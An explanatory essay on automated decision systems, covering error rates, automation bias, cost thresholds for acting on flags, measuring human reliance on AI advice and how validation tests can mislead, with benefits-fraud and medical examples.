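# Automated decisions: do organisations rely on them in proportion to their measured accuracy?

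## Automated decisions, error rates and over-reliance

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a case, or produces a score or recommendation that a person uses to make it. Welfare offices use such systems to select claims for investigation, banks to grant or refuse loans, hospitals to read scans, police forces to match faces and employers to sort applicants. All these systems make mistakes, and researchers or regulators have measured how often some of them do. Over-reliance means giving a system's output more weight than its measured reliability and the consequences of error justify, and under-reliance means giving it less.

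### From automatic decisions to advice

Some organisations let software make decisions alone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts without properly informing the drivers or giving them adequate human review. Uber could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The investigation covered 2018 to 2022, and Uber said it would appeal.

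In other cases, a person signs the decision and software contributes to it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains rules for federal departments, counts all such cases as partial automation. The rules cover systems that recommend approval or denial to an officer, score the client, or just summarise the client's file. This broad scope makes sense because an officer who reads only the summary cannot correct for what it leaves out. The test is whether the software replaces or assists human judgment, so the rules don't cover a program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation plainly requires it.

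Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. As Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*, EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must amount to more than "a token review" to take a decision out of that category. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, ruling in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA that the score can itself be the automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it.

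The same software can automate a decision fully or only partly, depending on what people do with its output, and its users may be wrong about which it does. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, applies a test of "meaningful human involvement" in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). After speaking to 30 employers about recruitment software, it concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions. These employers did not realise this, according to an article on the legal-guide site Chambers.

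### The four outcomes

Take a system that flags benefit claims as fraudulent. A claim is either fraudulent or honest, and the system either flags it or lets it pass, which gives four possible outcomes. Here they are for an invented batch of 1,000 claims, 50 of them fraudulent:

| | Fraudulent (50) | Honest (950) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (140)** | 45 true positives | 95 false positives |
| **Not flagged (860)** | 5 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

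Three rates follow from the table, and each answers a different question.

- Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the system catches: 45 / (45 + 5) = 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags: 95 / (95 + 855) = 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent: 45 / (45 + 95), or about 32%.

The system gets 900 of the 1,000 claims right, so its vendor can truthfully call it "90% accurate". About two-thirds of the claimants it flags are honest, so an officer who takes that figure to mean that nine in ten of them are cheating is badly mistaken. The figure also doesn't measure how much fraud the system finds. A second system that caught only 10 of the 50 fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged 60 honest ones would also be 90% accurate, and a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

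Precision is only 32% because the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent, is just 5%. Honest claims so outnumber fraudulent ones that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. Whether 32% is good enough to open an inquiry, or to stop a payment, depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Careful researchers can report several reliability figures for one device. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes a computerised monitor that prompted people through a simulated flight task. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Skitka rates it 94% reliable in giving notice, 94% in giving correct instructions, and 88% across all events. All three figures are fair, but a buyer who saw only one could not tell which kind of reliability it measured.

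### Accuracy and validity

Calculating any of the rates above requires ground truth, an independent record of which claims were fraudulent. Even if that record is perfect, a system may lack validity, because what it predicts or measures may not be what the decision should be based on.

Software can average an Uber driver's ratings correctly, but a low average may reflect heavy traffic or passengers' prejudices as much as bad driving. Similarly, a benefits agency might have a system that predicts overpayments very well. If the agency uses those predictions to decide whom to investigate for fraud, it will also investigate people who misread a form and people who were overpaid because of the agency's own mistakes.

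In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) describe how a government official might use a system's recommendation to make a different type of decision from the one it was designed for. They suggest that a court could treat the result as a decision based on an irrelevant consideration or an error of fact. An accuracy figure applies only to the use for which it was measured. Repeating the original test would not reveal the fault, because the system would pass again.

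### Automation bias

The study of people who follow machines too readily began in aviation. By the 1990s computers in airliners were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and diagnosing malfunctions, and psychologists wanted to know what happened when the computers were wrong. In an early simulation of an engine fire by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, three-quarters of the pilots who had an automated checklist followed its advice to shut down the wrong engine. In 1996 Mosier and Skitka used the term automation bias for people's habit of treating a machine's prompts as a "heuristic replacement", or mental shortcut, for watching and checking things themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, instead of other available evidence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also used the idea in a study of pilots in "glass cockpits", which have computer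 screens instead of dials.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by acting on a wrong output, as the pilots did, and an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a caseworker makes a commission error by stopping a payment on a mistaken fraud flag, while a doctor makes an omission error by overlooking a tumour in plain view on a scan that the software left unmarked. Kazim and Tomlinson associate commission errors with systems that recommend and omission errors with systems that alert. Omission errors are probably harder for an organisation to find afterwards, because the file contains no wrong recommendation for an auditor to notice.

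Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a mistake made with a machine's help counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was accessible. A pilot who obeys a faulty instruction may be showing automation bias if the flight instruments contradict it, but not if nothing does. They count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise it as contradictory by making the effort. Evidence in a database that nobody has time to open is not accessible in this sense.

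### Weak and strong forms

Researchers have offered two explanations for automation bias. One is that people save effort by following the machine's cue instead of doing their own search. The other is that they trust the machine more than it deserves. Jovchevski and colleagues build on these explanations to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. A user shows weak bias by following the system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it, and strong bias by following the system despite knowing of that evidence.

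Their main example is a radiologist whose software labels a lung nodule benign, although the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and the patient has smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs. The radiologist shows the strong form if they see the signs, judge that the nodule is probably not benign, and still discharge the patient because they trust the software over their own judgement. A radiologist who discharges the patient on the label alone, without looking at the scan, shows the weak form.

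The patient fares the same in both cases, but Jovchevski and colleagues judge the two doctors differently. The doctor who never looked at the evidence was negligent, because it was available, the job required looking at it, and the failure exposed someone else to avoidable harm. The other doctor looked but then gave up the decision, treating the software's output as more authoritative than a judgment formed on the facts of the case. Asked to justify the discharge, this doctor could say only that the system is usually right. The philosophers argue that this is not enough where lives or fundamental interests are at stake, because a human was kept there to weigh the particular case. They find an error made this way even more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous machine to which someone had openly delegated the decision.

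They do allow that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot check in reasonable time. This exception may be wide in practice. If a system's measured error rate is well below the radiologist's, siding with the software when the two disagree could be justified. In one experiment that they cite, pathologists dropped their own estimate for an AI's 67 times, which made the answer better in 29 cases and worse in 38. Knowing that a pathologist had deferred was therefore not enough to tell whether the switch was a good one.

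Jovchevski and colleagues also give a stronger example, in which a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't confident, and an AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people who live on gig work, but defers to it anyway, citing its good general record. They call this deference biased if the decision turns out wrong. That condition seems unnecessary, because the officer had a specific reason to doubt that the general record applied to this applicant, and so had reason to be cautious whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

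### Under-reliance

People also ignore machines they should heed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, which often occur because the alarm's sensitivity was set without considering the base rate. In the invented fraud system, an investigator who has checked 140 flags and found that 45 were right and 95 were for honest claimants may well stop reading later flags carefully, including the correct ones.

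Later psychologists have used the term "algorithm aversion" for a related habit of discounting a system's advice after seeing it err, even though it outperforms human judgment. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that research had found both under-use and over-reliance to be frequent. Evidence that people sometimes follow bad advice therefore does not show that they rely on machines too much overall.

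### The person and the organisation

Someone other than the individual reviewer decides how long each case gets, what other evidence the screen shows, and what happens to staff who disagree with the software. An agency that receives 600 flags a week and pays for twenty hours of review allows two minutes a flag, whatever its manual requires. If a proper check takes half an hour, a reviewer who accepts the flags without one is not showing automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because they exclude errors that stem from an unreasonable workload. Any over-reliance is the agency's, and even the agency might not be at fault if the flags are seldom wrong and a wrong one does little harm.

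Parasuraman and Riley called it "abuse" when designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on human performance. They warned that abuse can lead operators to both misuse and disuse automation.

Two American air-defence systems with very similar functions show how far an organisation's rules can shape its reliance on automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS, both of which can identify a target and fire with or without a human command. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and trained its crews with rote drills. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft, and three aircrew died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human operator confirmed the wrong target.

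The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each radar track and taught them that parts of AEGIS were prone to fail. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation. It is a less clear example than the Patriot case, because the ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and the crew may have misread the display under stress rather than distrusted it.

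Organisations can also lead people to rely on tools they have little trust in. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable at predicting future behaviour. They still preferred to use the tools because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A published error rate would probably not have changed their practice, since they already doubted the predictions.

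## How much reliance an error rate can justify

An agency can use a system's error rates and the base rate to work out how often a flag will be right. To decide whether to act on the flag, it must also weigh the benefit of acting correctly against the harm of acting wrongly. That comparison determines a threshold, the lowest chance of being right at which acting is worthwhile. An agency is over-relying on its system if it acts on flags whose chance of being right is below that threshold.

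### The cost threshold

Let p be the chance that a flag is right. Acting on a right flag gains B compared with leaving the claim alone, and acting on a wrong flag loses C. On average, acting is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for acting is a 50% chance of being right. The threshold is 90% if the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, and 10% if it is a ninth as large.

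The rule is standard in machine learning. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives a version that it credits to Elkan, which replaces B with the cost of a missed case because the gain from catching a case is the loss avoided. Medical researchers also use the rule in reverse, to infer how someone weighs the two kinds of error from the risk at which they would act. Suppose a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, an agency that stops payments on flags with 20% precision is acting as if the gain from a right stop were at least four times the cost of a wrong one.

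Changing the weight given to each type of error can reverse a decision even when the software stays the same. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to donor kidneys, which can stay in the standard sequence of offers or leave it. If wrongly removing a kidney is given half the weight of wrongly keeping it, a kidney should stay only if the chance that it belongs in the sequence is at least two-thirds. The researchers also tested ratios between these weights from 0.1 to 9, which lowered the threshold from 91% to 10%.

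The rule works only if p is a real probability, but many systems produce only a score that ranks cases. As *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, the probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance turn out to be positive. A fraud score of 80 out of 100 may just mean that the claim looks more suspicious than most.

### Who bears the costs

Suppose a benefits agency runs 1,000,000 claims through a system, and 2% of them, or 20,000, are wrongly paid. The system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it flags 18,000 of the wrongly paid claims and 49,000 of the 980,000 correct ones. This means 27% of its 67,000 flags are right.

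Now suppose that stopping a wrongly paid claim saves the agency £1,000, and that stopping a correct one costs £100 in staff time to put right. The agency's threshold is 100 / 1,100, or 9%. Since 27% is above that, the agency stops all 67,000 payments and saves a net £13.1 million.

The 49,000 people whose payments the agency wrongly stopped are also harmed. They may miss rent, borrow at high interest or spend days on the phone, as could have happened to families whose child benefit the UK tax authority HMRC stopped because of faulty travel records. If that harm comes to £900 a person, C is £1,000 and the threshold rises to 50%. At that level of harm, the same policy does £31 million more harm than good. The agency's arithmetic was correct, but it set the threshold too low because it left out costs to other people.

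The £1,000 saving is also a loss to the claimant who no longer receives it. The agency counts it as a gain because the claimant wasn't entitled to the money. Giving that reason less weight means using a smaller B, which raises the threshold further.

An organisation that ignores the harm its errors do to outsiders can also act too rarely. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) gives the example of software that picks job applicants for interview. Inviting an unqualified applicant wastes some time on both sides, while if a qualified applicant is passed over, that person loses a job opportunity and the employer loses a good candidate. An employer that counts only its own losses will invite too few people. In the guidance, which is under review, the ICO tells organisations to weigh each kind of error by its severity and warns that some systems are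 not accurate enough to justify using at all.

Few organisations could state B and C in pounds. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, draws on a 1959 paper by Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators discover how they rank competing values only by choosing between actual policies. This makes the rule hard to apply, but an agency can partly overcome the difficulty by working backwards, as with the biopsy. Officials who can't price a missed rent payment may still be able to say whether they would accept 49 wrong stops for every 18 right ones. *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* treats the choice of an acceptable error rate as a value judgment, and therefore recommends that public authorities make their error analysis transparent.

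### What a reviewer adds

Many agencies have a person check each flag before acting on it. The value of this check depends on what share of wrong flags the reviewer catches and what share of correct flags they clear by mistake. In the last column below, a correct stop is worth £1,000 and a wrong one minus £1,000, before the cost of the review.

| Reviewer | Wrong stops | Right stops | Share of stops that are right | Net value |
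|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49,000 | 18,000 | 27% | −£31.0m |
| Catches 80% of wrong flags, clears no right ones | 9,800 | 18,000 | 65% | +£8.2m |
| Catches 80%, clears 10% of right ones | 9,800 | 16,200 | 62% | +£6.4m |
| Catches 20%, clears no right ones | 39,200 | 18,000 | 31% | −£21.2m |
| Catches 20%, clears 20% of right ones | 39,200 | 14,400 | 27% | −£24.8m |

The policy does more good than harm if the reviewer catches 80% of wrong flags, but it still does a great deal of harm if the reviewer catches only 20%, even though a human checks every case.

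The reviewer in the bottom row does no better than chance, clearing a fifth of the correct flags and a fifth of the wrong ones, so the share of stops that are correct stays at 27%. Having this reviewer does less damage than having none only because the agency stops fewer payments.

For this policy to break even, a reviewer who follows every right flag must reject at least 63% of the wrong ones. More generally, if a reviewer follows a share *a* of right flags and a share *b* of wrong ones, the review multiplies the odds that an action is right by *a*/*b*. A reviewer who follows both at the same rate therefore leaves the odds at their initial 18 to 49. One who follows all the right flags and a fifth of the wrong ones multiplies the odds by five, to 90 to 49, so 65% of actions are right.

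Good checking also takes time. At half an hour each, 67,000 flags need 33,500 hours, roughly a year's work for 20 people. At £30 an hour this costs about £1 million, which the careful reviewers easily repay. Because reviewers check only flagged claims, no reviewer recovers any of the 2,000 wrongly paid claims that the system never flagged.

### Why agreement proves little

An auditor can't tell whether staff rely too much on software just from learning that they follow it 95% of the time. Suppose a system makes 1,000 flags, of which 950 are right, and two reviewers each override 50, so both follow it 95% of the time. One overrides exactly the 50 wrong flags and makes no mistakes. The other overrides 50 at random, including on average only two or three wrong ones, and makes about 95 mistakes.

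The auditor can tell the two reviewers apart only by comparing how often each follows the system when it is right and when it is wrong. The first reviewer follows it 100% of the time when it is right and 0% when it is wrong, while the second follows it 95% of the time in both cases. An agency can estimate both rates by fully investigating a random sample of flags, including some that its reviewers cleared.

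*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how an overall rate can mislead. The researchers asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusion from each source, and they followed its advice more often when the two conclusions agreed. But the researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether its sources agreed or not, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct. The display made people follow the advice more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

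When advice is right three times in four, people who follow it more will often make more accurate decisions, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether people can tell right advice from wrong, so Mishra and colleagues sorted decisions into four groups, by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

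Researchers learn more about reliance if they record people's answers before showing them the advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), one common measure is the switch fraction, or how often people change their answer to match the AI's. Another is the weight of advice, or how far they move towards the AI's answer. Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved three-quarters of the way. Neither measure shows whether people were right to change their answers.

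To measure over-reliance and under-reliance, researchers look separately at the cases where only the person was right at first and those where only the AI was. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as giving up a correct answer for wrong advice, and "incorrect self-reliance" as keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that wrong advice misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct, while they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped. The study concludes that under-reliance was the larger problem, but the two percentages are shares of different totals, so they don't by themselves show which mistake happened more often.

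These definitions judge reliance by how each case turned out, which can be unfair to the person. If an AI is right 99% of the time and nothing in the file distinguishes the case it gets wrong, following it in that case is reasonable even though the result is bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. It defines reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment. Cases where the two agree do not count, because nobody can tell whose judgment the person followed.

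Guo and colleagues then divide a person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose an officer and a system disagree about 1,000 claims, the system is right about 600 of them, and the files contain enough information to settle every claim.

1. Always following the system gets 600 right. This is the baseline, the best anyone can do without looking at individual cases.
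2. The ideal decision-maker follows the system in exactly those 600 cases and gets all 1,000 right. Good judgment can therefore add up to 400 correct decisions.
3. A real officer follows the system 80% of the time, choosing at random. This gets 480 + 80 = 560 right.
4. An ideal decision-maker forced to follow the system 80% of the time would follow it in all 600 cases where it is right and 200 where it is wrong, and get 800 right.

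The officer's reliance loss is 1,000 − 800 = 200 decisions, and the discrimination loss is 800 − 560 = 240. Guo and colleagues divide each by the possible gain of 400, giving 0.5 and 0.6. The total exceeds 1 because the officer did worse than someone who always followed the system.

The two losses need different remedies. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with AI advice, and suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this did little harm to their results. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. Guo and colleagues fitted their ideal decision-maker to the experiment's own answers, which gave it an unrealistic advantage, but a more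 cautious version led them to the same conclusions.

In another experiment, which asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that their own opinions added almost nothing, and the best available strategy was close to following it every time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) would not call that appropriate reliance, because people who accept everything an accurate system suggests are "merely complying" with it. The approach of Guo and colleagues seems more useful for judging an organisation. Under it, following every flag is justified if flags are right often enough to clear the cost threshold and reviewers can't tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Below that threshold, following every flag is over-reliance, even if the reviewers made an honest effort.

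### Comparison with human decision-makers

Defenders of automated decisions often reply that people make mistakes too, and that the fair comparison is with whoever would otherwise decide. A lot of evidence supports them. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces it back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 simple factors, such as whether they had ever held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess's method did about as well as the better of two prison psychiatrists on each kind of prediction, and it gave an answer for every prisoner, while the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain.

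In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons of statistical rules with expert judgment and concluded that the rules were seldom worse and often much better. A review by Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 predictions. Mechanical methods were clearly better in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition from how researchers score predictions. Suppose a share q of the people with a certain record go on to reoffend. A forecaster gives everyone with that record the same probability p of reoffending, and the penalty for each prediction is the square of its error. The average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. If the future resembles the past, the best forecast is therefore the group's past rate, and an expert with the same data can at best match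 it.

Experts sometimes know things that are not in the data. In Meehl's example, a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl accepted that an expert might notice the leg, but said one should count how often the expert's exceptions turn out to be right, and ignore them if the table still does better. An agency can test its reviewers' overrides in the same way. If it never checks them, it can't know whether the reviewers are noticing relevant facts that the system missed or doing no better than chance.

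The best-known modern version of the argument concerns bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared American judges with an algorithm that predicted what defendants would do if released. In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. These figures are estimates, because outcomes were visible only for defendants whom judges had released. The study used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to help correct for this.

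Critics cite Dressel and Farid's finding that untrained people predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in American courts. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment, but algorithms beat people on the three other datasets they tested. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges and caseworkers rarely get such prompt feedback, so the wider gap is probably more realistic.

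A system can make better decisions than people and still not be worth acting on. In the benefits example, suppose that officers choosing claims by hand would find 60% of the wrongly paid ones and wrongly pick 10% of the rest. They would correctly stop 12,000 claims and wrongly stop 98,000, a net loss of £86 million. The system's loss is much smaller, at £31 million, but stopping no claims would lose nothing.

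Narayanan makes a similar point about the bail study. Kleinberg and colleagues show that prediction could improve on judges' decisions whatever trade-off society chooses between crime and detention, but they don't say which trade-off is right. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to find out by asking people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. In Inquest, they ask, for example, how many crimes must be prevented to outweigh detaining ten people for three months. They found that people considered even short periods in jail very harmful, and concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to detain. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence for an exact threshold. But if they are even roughly right, an algorithm could be much better than judges at choosing whom to jail and still not be accurate enough to justify jailing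 anyone.

### Scale, reasons and appeals

Software repeats its mistakes, whereas human officials' mistakes vary from day to day and from one official to the next. Suppose the agency checks claims every year for five years. If each honest claimant has a random 5% chance of being wrongly flagged each year, the chance of being flagged all five times is about 3 in 10 million, so it will probably happen to none of the 980,000. If the system errs because of a fixed feature, such as an unusual pattern of rent payments, it may flag the same 49,000 people every year. The false positive rate is 5% in both cases, but C is higher when the same people are flagged each year, because repeated stops can ruin a household that could have survived one.

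Defenders can answer that a single correction to the software would help all 49,000 at once, while retraining hundreds of officials is slow and uncertain. But the agency gets this benefit only if it compares each year's wrong flags with the next year's to find repeated errors, and then fixes them.

Another objection is that people are entitled to a decision based on reasons that apply to them. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. The statistician Bradford Hill replied to similar complaints in medicine that doctors, too, can only choose treatments by what happened to earlier patients. Hill's reply works for predictions, where nobody has direct evidence of the outcome yet, but less well for accusations. An agency can investigate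 whether a claimant misreported their income last year, and a figure for similar claimants is a poor substitute for that investigation.

An agency can answer much of this objection by using flags only to choose which claims to examine, then deciding each claim on the evidence it finds. Examining a file also does less harm than stopping a payment, so a less accurate flag can justify it. The ICO supports this approach in its guidance, which says organisations should record such outputs as statistically informed guesses rather than facts.

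People also need a way to challenge mistakes, and handling appeals costs money. If half of the 49,000 wrongly flagged claimants appealed and each appeal took three hours, the agency would need 73,500 hours, more than twice the time needed to check every flag beforehand. Narayanan notes that vendors promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision. He has seen few attempts to measure what human oversight and appeals cost. Until an agency measures those costs, it can't know whether its system saves money.

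### The case against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes the most developed argument that accuracy cannot justify an important class of systems, which it calls predictive optimisation. These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and the prediction is the basis for a decision about that person. COMPAS fits this definition, but the argument applies only partly to the claims example, because software that checks whether someone's current benefit payment is correct does not predict a future outcome.

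They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible cases and studied eight in detail, including tools for lending, hiring and child protection. They identified seven flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because they are moving to another city, in which case tutoring won't help.
- The thing predicted may be a poor stand-in for what matters, as when arrests stand in for crimes.
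- The people a system judges may differ from those in its training data.
- Some events in people's lives are hard for anyone to predict.
- When two groups have different base rates, a calibrated system generally can't give them equal false positive rates.
- Proper appeals use up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system they examined. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise. They say civil society currently has to prove harm again and again.

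The evidence for these flaws is uneven. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, all seven findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute such gaps to secretive developers and a lack of research, but missing evidence can't show that a flaw is serious. Most of the flaws also affect human judgment. A parole board, for example, predicts an uncertain future from arrest records, and prisoners learn what it likes to hear. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

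They therefore suggest alternatives such as a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or a return to simple published categories, like age groups for vaccination. A lottery suits college places or research grants better than bail. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a model by Shirali and colleagues in which aid guided by individual predictions does better than aid to whole units only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. Narayanan adds that an agency could sometimes do more good by spending its modelling budget on helping more people, even if it then identified the neediest slightly less well.

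### Which objections survive better accuracy

Suppose a new version of the benefits system cuts the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5%. It makes 4,900 wrong flags instead of 49,000, and 79% of its flags are correct. That is above the 50% threshold, so stopping payments on flags alone now gains £13.1 million, even after counting the harm to claimants. Appeals fall by 90%. The complaint that the outcome is too hard to predict is much weaker, and so is the complaint about unfamiliar populations, if the agency measured the improvement on its own claims. False positive rates may still differ between groups, but the difference harms fewer people.

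The 4,900 people still need a reason they can understand and a way to appeal. They may need these more than before, because officials who know the system is usually right have less cause to believe someone who says it is wrong. If the errors have a fixed cause, the same people may face them every year.

Better accuracy also doesn't fix a system that predicts the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes, or one that leads to an unhelpful action. A perfect forecast of which students will leave doesn't show which of them would stay if they were tutored. To find that out, a college would have to offer tutoring to some students and not others, and compare how many in each group stay.

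Wang and colleagues go too far in presuming that every predictive system is illegitimate, since the alternatives they propose can also fail and can be less accurate. Their demand that developers and users carry the burden of proof is easier to defend. Claimants can't observe how often flags are right across a million cases, and they don't know how much weight the agency gave their hardship when it set its threshold. The agency chose both the system and the threshold, and is in a much better position to test them.

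## Validation tests and how error rates can mislead

The base rate and false positive rate in the benefits example were assumptions. A real agency has to estimate them with a validation test, in which it runs the system on cases whose right answers it can find another way and counts the mistakes.

### How to measure an error rate

The agency starts by choosing its ground truth. For a benefits system, this might be a full investigation of each claim by an experienced officer who hasn't seen the system's output. An officer who has seen the output may follow it, and the agency would then be comparing the system partly with its own output.

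Some questions, such as the ICO's example of whether a social media post is offensive, have no independent answer. Software that closely matches a panel's verdicts can seem very accurate even though it is only reproducing the panel's average opinion.

Even test questions with plain answers need careful checking. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote AI test questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. After dropping the questions that people often got wrong, they audited the remaining 251 question sets and threw out 115 for faults such as ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. Without such an audit, an agency may count some of a system's correct answers as errors and some of its errors as correct.

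Next, the agency draws a random sample from the kind of cases the system will handle, leaving out any the developer used to build the system. It runs the exact version it plans to use on this sample, with the same cut-off for raising a flag, and sorts the results into the four outcomes.

Finally, it states how uncertain the measured error rates are. Suppose the agency investigates 5,000 random claims and finds that 100 were wrongly paid, of which the system had flagged 90. The measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 94%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 tests out of 100.) The system also flagged 245 of the 4,900 correct claims, a false positive rate of 5%, with an interval of 4.4% to 5.6%. This interval is much narrower because the sample contains 49 times as many correct claims as wrongly paid ones. When the base rate is low,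 an agency has to investigate many claims to learn how many wrong payments its system misses.

### What a test with no errors shows

A system that makes no mistakes in a test may still have a substantial error rate. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets all n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the error rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

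(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 1%, a tester needs 299 cases without a mistake, because a system with a 1% error rate has slightly less than a 5% chance of getting all 299 right. If the system makes one mistake, the tester needs 473 cases in total to support the same claim.

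| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The formula fails if the cases aren't independent. Five hundred photographs of the same ten patients are much weaker evidence than photographs of 500 patients.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

In October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne without a visit to a doctor. The software analyses photographs of the patient's face and chooses from a short list of approved topical treatments. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that this stage covers 100 patients. In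 the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, a physician reviews every case after the AI has issued the prescription. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month.

If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 3,000 bad prescriptions for every 100,000 patients. If they find none in 500 cases, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%.

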